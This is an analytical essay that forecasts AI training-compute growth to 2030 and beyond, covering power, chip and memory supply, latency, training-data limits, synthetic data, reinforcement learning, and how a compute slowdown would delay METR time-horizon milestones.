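Efficiency may be improving more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, the largest known data centre in the spring of 2026, had 1.1 GW of power for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas the study's trend implied about 1,040 by then. One site filled with Amazon's own chips is weak evidence about the whole industry, but a developer that falls short of the fourfold efficiency gain needs proportionally more power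 for the same training run.

### Chip manufacturing

Chip factories print processors on silicon wafers. Epoch AI found that wafers were unlikely to run short soon, because the two million H100 processors expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the suitable capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which come later in production, looked more restrictive. Each AI processor needs HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

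TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month by December 2024, and then by 60% annually. Forecasts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ranged from 45% to 60% growth a year. From these figures and chipmakers' forecasts, Epoch AI projected that the output of AI processors would grow by 30–100% a year. It assumed that one developer would own 10–40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of its share for training. Its central estimate for a single training run was the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million H100s, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

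Chip output has exceeded forecasts. The study cited an expected 1.5–2 million H100s for 2024, but Epoch AI's later quarterly estimates add up to about 2.7 million, counting both the H100 and its close successor, the H200. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI had calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s, which would require a world supply of about 100 million if one developer could obtain at most a fifth of it. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

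### Latency

Adding chips doesn't always shorten a training run. In each step, data passes through the layers of the network in order and then back, and the chips exchange results before the next step starts. Each exchange takes some minimum time, or latency, however many chips take part. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, called the critical batch size, the extra text adds little. Further training then requires more steps, run one after another, so the minimum time per step limits how much training fits into a year.

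Epoch AI worked this out for an extreme case, a run spread across data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The signals need 0.11 seconds per step, so at most 240 million steps fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens (pieces of text) in each step, the model would see about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Under a common rule of thumb, the best model for a given budget has one parameter, or adjustable number, for every 20 tokens, and training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The largest run is then

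6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × (1.4 × 10¹⁶)² ≈ 6 × 10³¹ FLOP

For current chip systems in general, Epoch AI put the latency limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

Bandwidth limits such a network more tightly than latency does. With a single present-day switch, exchanging updates for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds per step, which caps the training run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to use many faster switches in parallel by 2030, so it put the limit between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Nobody has tested the latency limit, because even its lower end is 6,000 times the compute used for Grok 4.

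### Combining the ceilings

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power sets the lowest limit. The geometric midpoint of the range for training across several sites is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI concluded that runs of about this size would probably be possible by 2030. Fourfold yearly growth would reach about the same size by then, so the study found room for the existing trend to continue but not for much faster growth.

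Taking the lowest central estimate slightly overstates the result, because chips could turn out to be scarcer than power. If the two limits are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the median of whichever is lower is about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The correction is small here, but it grows when several limits have similar central estimates.

Training runs have stayed close to this path. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times what fourfold growth from Llama 3.1 would have given. For the largest run to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, training compute would need to grow 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4's level.

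### Growth rates in 2026

| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 5 months |

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, gives the first rate, which is the best guide to what the supply chain can deliver. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when sales of Nvidia's H100 surged, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments can also change a lot in a single quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped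 the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the computing power it shipped in the second.

The total stock grew faster than new sales for several years, at 3.3-fold a year from 2022, because sales surged in 2023 when the stock was still small. Chips from the past two years always make up most of the total, so the stock eventually grows at the same rate as new sales. By mid-2026 the two rates were almost equal.

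The largest data centre can grow faster than the chip supply because companies are putting more of their chips in one place. The difference may also be partly noise, because Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to only ten data points, several of them from the same few sites, and estimated the sites' capacity mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it varied the data within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, a range that includes the 2.5-fold growth in new chips.

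The size of the largest site also increases in jumps. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until late 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million around January 2028. At a third of peak speed, Hyperion could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of the 2030 ceiling. The tenfold increase needed to reach that ceiling would take two years at 3.3-fold annual growth, or a little over three years if sites only doubled each year.

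These planned sites are smaller than the system in the spending projection. Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times as much as Hyperion. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach that level in spring 2029. A developer could get there sooner by linking several campuses, but Epoch AI says this is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only for smaller clusters.

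Worldwide, money looks like the tighter limit from 2027. Goldman's spending forecast implied that new compute would grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, both below the 2.5-fold growth that chipmakers have been delivering. The spending and supply projections aren't fully independent, however, because Goldman's strategists had power and memory shortages in mind when they expected spending to slow. Shortages also raise prices, so capital expenditure can rise without buying more compute. Converting dollars into chips therefore requires current prices, and subtracting for a shortage that the spending forecast already includes would count it twice.

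### Memory and inference

Capacity for inference has grown faster than raw computing power because generating text depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates this with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To produce each new token, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips must read about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, along with a record of each user's conversation. With 100 users, reading memory takes about 0.9 seconds per 1,000 tokens of output, while the arithmetic takes 0.05 seconds at most, so faster arithmetic alone would barely help.

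In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. The index estimates how many AI agent requests a chip can serve at once. Memory has a large effect on the score because agents work with long histories, and the index assumes 262,000 tokens of stored context per request. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that agent capacity had grown almost twice as much as 8-bit computing power.

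Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Blackwell chips supply 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak computing power. On the index, one GB300, the newest Blackwell model, can do the work of eight H200s. The move to Rubin should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip, and the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. These smaller gains suggest that the 4.6-fold annual growth will slow. The index measures potential output, and when Epoch AI tested it with a newer Kimi model, a GB300 reached about half the predicted level.

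More efficient inference could free chips for research, but growing demand has absorbed the gain so far. Epoch AI's proxies for token demand grow about tenfold a year, while it estimated that supply grows 3.4-fold for a fixed model and context length. The demand figures are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. If the gap persists, developers will have to raise prices, move users to smaller models or take chips away from experiments and training.

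Better inference chips also use more of the scarce memory. A GB300 carries about 55% more HBM than a GB200, the Blackwell model before it. If HBM output grew by only 45% a year, the low end of the 2024 forecasts, switching from the GB200 to the GB300 would use a full year's growth without adding any chips. Manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, which accounted for much of the growth in 2024, but this leaves less memory for other buyers. Projections that count only processors miss this limit, so forecasts need separate estimates of how many chips the supply of wafers, packaging and memory would each allow.

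### Grid connections and local opposition

Power plants cost less than the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, and expected this to reach about 40% by 2030 because a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines need about ten years, new American plants wait an average of five years to connect, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. Power therefore seems to limit how quickly and where developers can build more than how much they can eventually build.

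At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, a shortage of grid power has slowed growth without ending it. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the site could grow to twenty buildings, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight for the time being. Crusoe, which is building the site, expected those eight to reach their full 1.2 GW by mid-2026. Epoch AI's data show about half of the planned computing power running that May and the rest due in November. Microsoft is adding an even larger expansion next to the site, due in late 2027.

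Opposition can also slow construction. Two utilities contested Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and asked for a cap of 300, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Power lines and gas pipelines often meet political resistance, and residents may object to the data centre itself. A developer that loses a site still has its money and chips, so it will usually build elsewhere after a delay. A projection should therefore treat scattered opposition as added lead time. Opposition would reduce the total capacity built only if so many places refused that developers ran out of sites with enough power.

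### Growth after the slowdown

Physical supply also gives a second estimate of how fast compute will grow once the boom in spending ends. Nesov put that rate at 1.4-fold a year, and a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* put it at 1.56-fold. The commenter split training compute into

chip area produced × FLOP per second per unit of area × share of chips used for the run × length of run

For the next few years, the commenter expected chip area to grow 1.65-fold a year, performance per area 1.35-fold and the share of chips used for one run 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 3.3-fold annual growth in the compute used for one run, close to Nesov's 3.55-fold for the same period. The share must eventually stop rising. Growth in chip area would also slow, because much of it comes from factory capacity that had been used for other products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute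 Crunch* (2026) notes that chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI.

The commenter estimated that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Starting from 10%, AI would use half of that capacity in about five years if its chip area grew 1.65-fold a year and total capacity grew 1.2-fold. Another commenter expected factories to run short earlier, around 2028, but did not have exact numbers. Once factories run short, AI chip output could grow only about as fast as TSMC and its competitors build new ones. For the long run, the first commenter estimated that chip area would grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per area 1.2-fold, so total performance would grow 1.56-fold a year.

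This estimate is hard to reconcile with flat spending, which Nesov assumes in estimating 1.4-fold growth. If developers spend the same amount each year but buy 30% more chip area, the price per unit of area has to fall by 23% a year. At the commenter's rate, repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take 17 years, and the price would have to fall by about 99% over that time. Lower profit margins at Nvidia could account for only a small part of that drop, and Nesov expects wafers to become more expensive. If the price of chip area stays constant, 1.56-fold growth requires spending to rise by 30% a year.

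Data on factory investment support the same conclusion. TSMC's wafer capacity grew 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, while its capital spending grew 15%. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that raising capital spending by 50% a year would increase total wafer capacity by about 27% a year. Even that is slightly below the commenter's 30%, and TSMC would be unlikely to invest so much if its customers had stopped increasing their spending. Epoch AI projected growth of 5–20% a year for the most advanced wafers. Combined with the commenter's 1.2-fold improvement in performance per area, compute would grow 1.26-fold to 1.44-fold a year.

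Recent prices also support a figure near Nesov's. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 2.5-fold after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Comparing only those endpoints gives a rise of 1.4-fold a year, while a trend fitted to all the quarters gives 1.49-fold. If AI budgets stop growing, 1.4-fold is therefore the better central estimate. The 1.56-fold rate suits a milder slowdown, in which AI companies still raise their spending by about 30% a year and chipmakers keep building factories to match.

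## Projecting how much training data remains

Language models learn by predicting text, so a larger training run needs more text as well as more chips. To judge whether data will slow progress, a forecaster has to estimate how much text future runs will need, how much exists, and how much developers lose by using less.

### How much data a training run needs

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training over 400 models of different sizes. They described the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with the formula

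loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the error from having too small a model and the error from having too little data.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one error only by increasing the other. The two exponents are nearly equal, at about 0.35, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore almost the same at every budget. The usual ratio of 20 follows if *B* is 2.85 times *A*. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used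 about the same compute.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of *C* FLOP needs

tokens = √(20 ÷ 6 × *C*)

Nesov expected the $140 billion system of 2028 to be capable of a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By this calculation, a run of that size would use about 410 trillion tokens to train a model with 20 trillion parameters.

Compute-optimal training data grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute calls for only 2.2-fold growth in data. Datasets have grown faster than that, at 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. One likely reason is overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

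### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the world had 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages. It projected that training datasets would exhaust this text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. A 2024 revision put the usable public text on the indexed web at about 400 trillion tokens and the median exhaustion date at 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If developers overtrained their largest models fivefold, the date would come a year earlier.

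Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling limits put the text in existing collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 100 trillion tokens. It put the indexed web at about 500 trillion, and the total with private text included at about 3,000 trillion. At the time, the largest known training dataset had 15 trillion tokens. With compute growing fourfold a year, Epoch AI expected training runs to need the whole indexed web in about five years.

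By spring 2025, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout had disclosed training datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the larger dataset holds about 30 trillion words, well above the top of the 2022 estimate for high-quality text. Datasets outgrew that stock on schedule, but developers kept expanding them with other material. The later dates are still plausible. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year from 40 trillion tokens, they will reach 400 trillion in the second half of 2027.

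### Why sparse models need more

Many recent models are sparse, meaning each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Training FLOP depend on the active parameters, the ones a token passes through, so a developer can add inactive parameters while barely increasing training FLOP.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models at several fixed compute budgets. At their best settings, sparser models had lower loss and fewer active parameters, so the same compute processed more tokens.

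In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov read from their plots that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times the dense figure when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. Meta had measured a best ratio of 40 for its dense Llama 3 405B, so Nesov took 240 as a plausible ratio for a very sparse model. The 2028 run would then need

√(240 ÷ 6 × 5 × 10²⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens,

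or 1,400 trillion, about three and a half times the figure from the 20-to-1 rule. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2.4 (the square root of six), and Meta's higher starting ratio for the rest.

The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest compute budget that Abnar and colleagues tested was 10²¹ FLOP, fifty million times smaller than the 2028 run. Developers may also have reasons to choose less sparse models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) confirmed that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same FLOP, but found that the sparsest used hardware so inefficiently that a denser design did better on a real cluster. Sparsity also helps some skills more than others. According to *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it improves memorisation, while reasoning is best near 20 tokens per parameter and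 holds up better in denser models when data is limited.

A developer short of text could therefore train a dense model, giving up some of the efficiency of a sparse one. At Meta's ratio of 40, the 2028 run would then need about 580 trillion tokens.

### Repeating data

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens, going through them four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. From about 400 runs, they fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

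fresh equivalent = unique tokens × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) ÷ 15))]

Five passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 4.5 times as much fresh text. Fourteen passes are equivalent to 9.7 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than sixteen times as much. Nesov suggested that a developer might reach the 1,400 trillion tokens by using 100 trillion fourteen times, but doubted that it would work well. By the formula, this would be equivalent to 970 trillion fresh tokens.

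A commenter on Nesov's essay suspected that further passes over very large datasets would lose their value sooner, because these datasets already explain the same facts in many different wordings. Nesov replied that adding bad text can do more harm than repeating good text. Muennighoff and colleagues got a better model by training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia than by training on the whole dataset.

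A later paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), found that too much repetition harms a model, and that each extra pass does more damage than the one before, especially in large models. It compared two ways to use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on 500 million unique tokens. A model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, chosen using the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, reached a perplexity of 19.3 (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better). A model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes reached 17.7. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training, reduced the damage from repetition by about 70%.

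Developers can also use spare compute to train an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined ensembles with larger models and stronger regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorising), and needed only about a fifth of the usual data. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on a fixed set of 100 million tokens. Their recipe was still improving at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas an earlier one gave its best result at 10¹⁹ and got worse with more compute. These datasets are about a million times smaller than a frontier developer's, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at full scale. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that as data becomes more expensive, developers should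 buy less of it and reuse it more.

### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the text on the indexed web. Audio would add 50 to 100 trillion.

These totals depend heavily on how a model encodes an image. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, which would multiply the count without adding information. It is also uncertain how much models learn about reasoning from images. Combining speech with text has improved some models, but Epoch AI found too little research to conclude that transfer between types of data works in general.

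Social media and messaging services hold about as much text as the high estimate for the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Paying people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

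### Synthetic data

Models can generate their own training text in almost any quantity. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The problem is quality, because models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, a failure known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk.

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A developer can have a model write many programs, then test them and train only on those that pass. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that this approach might also work for essays or research papers if models became good enough judges, but had not yet seen anyone do it successfully at the scale of frontier pretraining (the initial training on text). A year later, *AI in 2030* reported a widespread belief that the newest frontier models used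 synthetic data heavily.

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute it would take to generate training data. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its present one. The present model can write good enough text by reasoning step by step, because ten times the inference compute can substitute for about ten times the training compute. Generating a full dataset this way takes about as much compute as training the new model on it, so total compute doubles. At fivefold annual growth, compute doubles in about five months, so if the method works, it delays progress only briefly. If the generated text can't be checked reliably, quality may stop improving however much compute the developer uses.

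### Can reinforcement learning replace text?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires very little human text. According to *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data, from which the model generated trillions more.

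Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether this training creates new abilities or only draws out those that a model already has. If it creates new ones, developers can keep improving models by using more compute after they run out of web text. Otherwise, the pretrained model sets the limit, and that model depends on text.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. According to Nesov's essay, the trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Tripling the training from 150 to 450 steps barely changed the number of attempts at which this happened.

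An invented example shows how training can make a model much more useful without enabling it to solve anything new. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 80% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99% to 60%.

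Nesov concluded that reinforcement learning might mostly draw out abilities that models already have. In a separate experiment, researchers brought ordinary models close to the level of those trained with reinforcement learning by showing them 1,000 worked solutions, which seems too few to teach much that was new.

There are good reasons to doubt that this limit is permanent. With hundreds of attempts, a model can sometimes reach a correct answer by luck. The training runs were also short, and DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero had shown that reinforcement learning can build expert ability from nothing if run long enough. Epoch AI adds that reasoning models improve with more of this training, and that developers can draw on more than the model's own knowledge when generating data.

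Results from 2026 favour the more optimistic view. *AI in 2030* said that scaling had so far brought little improvement in autonomously proving substantive new theorems. AI systems have since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. A model from 2025 is unlikely to have found those proofs in a few hundred attempts. But the pretrained models have probably improved too, and the newer systems can use far more inference compute on a problem, so the proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

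### How much to lower the growth rate

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the largest training run data would support in 2030 is between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The estimate accounts for images, video, repetition and quality filtering, but not synthetic data. Its geometric midpoint is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, well above the 2 × 10²⁹ that power allows. If the range is a 90% interval, there is about a 12% chance that data is a tighter limit than power. But at Nesov's 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same data supports a run only a twelfth as large, and the chance rises to about 45%.

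A shortage of data doesn't stop a developer from using more compute, because the developer can train a larger model on the text available. The loss formula gives the cost. If a run has *k* times too little data, the fraction of its compute that still counts is

[(*k*^0.35 + *k*^−0.35) ÷ 2]^−5.7

The next table assumes that a developer has 100 trillion good tokens, finds no other data, and trains on those tokens five times, with each pass as useful as new data. It uses Nesov's ratio throughout.

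| Compute used (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Shortage (*k*) | Equivalent compute with enough data (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 400 trillion | None | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1,400 trillion | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,800 trillion | 5.7 | 7.4 × 10²⁸ |

The final fourfold increase in compute would thus help only as much as a twofold increase would with plentiful data. By mid-2030, the data shortage would reduce effective compute by a total of 0.43 orders of magnitude, or about 0.12 per year between now and then.

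This is a pessimistic case because it leaves out images, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Synthetic data alone would limit the total loss to 0.3 orders of magnitude if it works at twice the compute. A reasonable central deduction is about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year until 2030, with a range from zero to 0.12. The central deduction would reduce 3.3-fold annual growth in training compute to the equivalent of about 2.9-fold. A smaller deduction is appropriate if a forecaster's estimate of algorithmic progress already includes learning more from each token.

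If spending stops growing after that, data needs will grow more slowly too. Compute growth of 1.4-fold a year requires only 1.18-fold growth in data, while Epoch AI projects that the indexed web will grow by about 7% a year. Even in the pessimistic case, 1.4-fold compute growth would be equivalent to about 1.25-fold growth.

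## Converting slower compute growth into slower progress

How much a compute slowdown delays human-level AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. Better methods also drive progress, and if researchers would find them anyway, slower compute growth matters less. But researchers need compute for the experiments that test new methods, so a slowdown would slow progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

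Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this second possibility into a formula. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By their formula, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from two equations. The first is

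*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency gain from algorithmic progress, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is the compute spent on experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means new improvements get harder to find at a faster rate as old ones accumulate.

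Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. If *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until *A*^β catches up. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, which gives

growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

The first equation gives the growth of the time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

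growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting the long-run growth of *A* gives the main result:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If λ ÷ β was also constant, γ must have been constant too, so *F* is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

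Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate for OpenAI of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. If methods stayed the same, ten times the training compute would therefore lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. Ten times the research compute would lengthen it 7.7-fold, because better methods would add to the effect of larger training runs. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months.

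Two quantities that each grow at a steady rate will always look proportional, even if neither affects the other, so past trends can't show that compute caused the growth in time horizons. Evidence for that has to come from cases where compute varies while methods stay the same.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues found such cases in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. If *F* is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every family.

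Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave 30 data points. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters varied. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, using the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

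The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and some levelling off remained. Whitfill and colleagues used a less careful procedure than METR's usual one for the Llama horizons they measured directly on METR's tasks, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only the first equation, so it does not show whether slower growth in experiments would slow the discovery of new methods, an effect that accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

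Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The central estimate is well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, but the interval includes that guess.

A problem with the time-horizon scale could also keep time horizons from growing steadily with compute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between early 2023 and early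 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably took less compute than the same proportional growth would take now.

### The forecast and its delays

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's research compute. They estimated it for 2018 to 2025 from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended it to 2030 using OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

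With slower compute growth, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Compared with the old trend, the delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

Harder milestones slip further because AI has to cover more of the distance to them after compute slows. If the slowdown affects progress immediately, the delay is

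delay = (*s* − 1) × *T*

*T* is the time from the slowdown to the milestone on the old trend, and *s* is the old growth rate of compute divided by the new one, with both rates in doublings per year. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so if task length doubles every seven months on the old trend, one-month tasks come 14 months after one-week tasks. If compute growth halves, *s* is two, and choosing one-month tasks as the milestone instead of one-week tasks adds 14 months to the delay. If growth falls from fourfold a year to 1.4-fold, *s* is 4.1, and the same choice adds about 44 months.

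Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring longer tasks. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% milestone comes 2.3 doublings later, and halving compute growth delays it by 16 months more than it delays the 50% milestone. Practical use may require reliability much higher than 80%. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or higher, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect.

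Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which γ falls as compute rises, and it matched the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In that version, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so AI reaches fewer milestones before the slowdown begins, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two. The small improvement in fit depends on the few largest models in two families, so the seven-year figure is better treated as a pessimistic case than as a central estimate.

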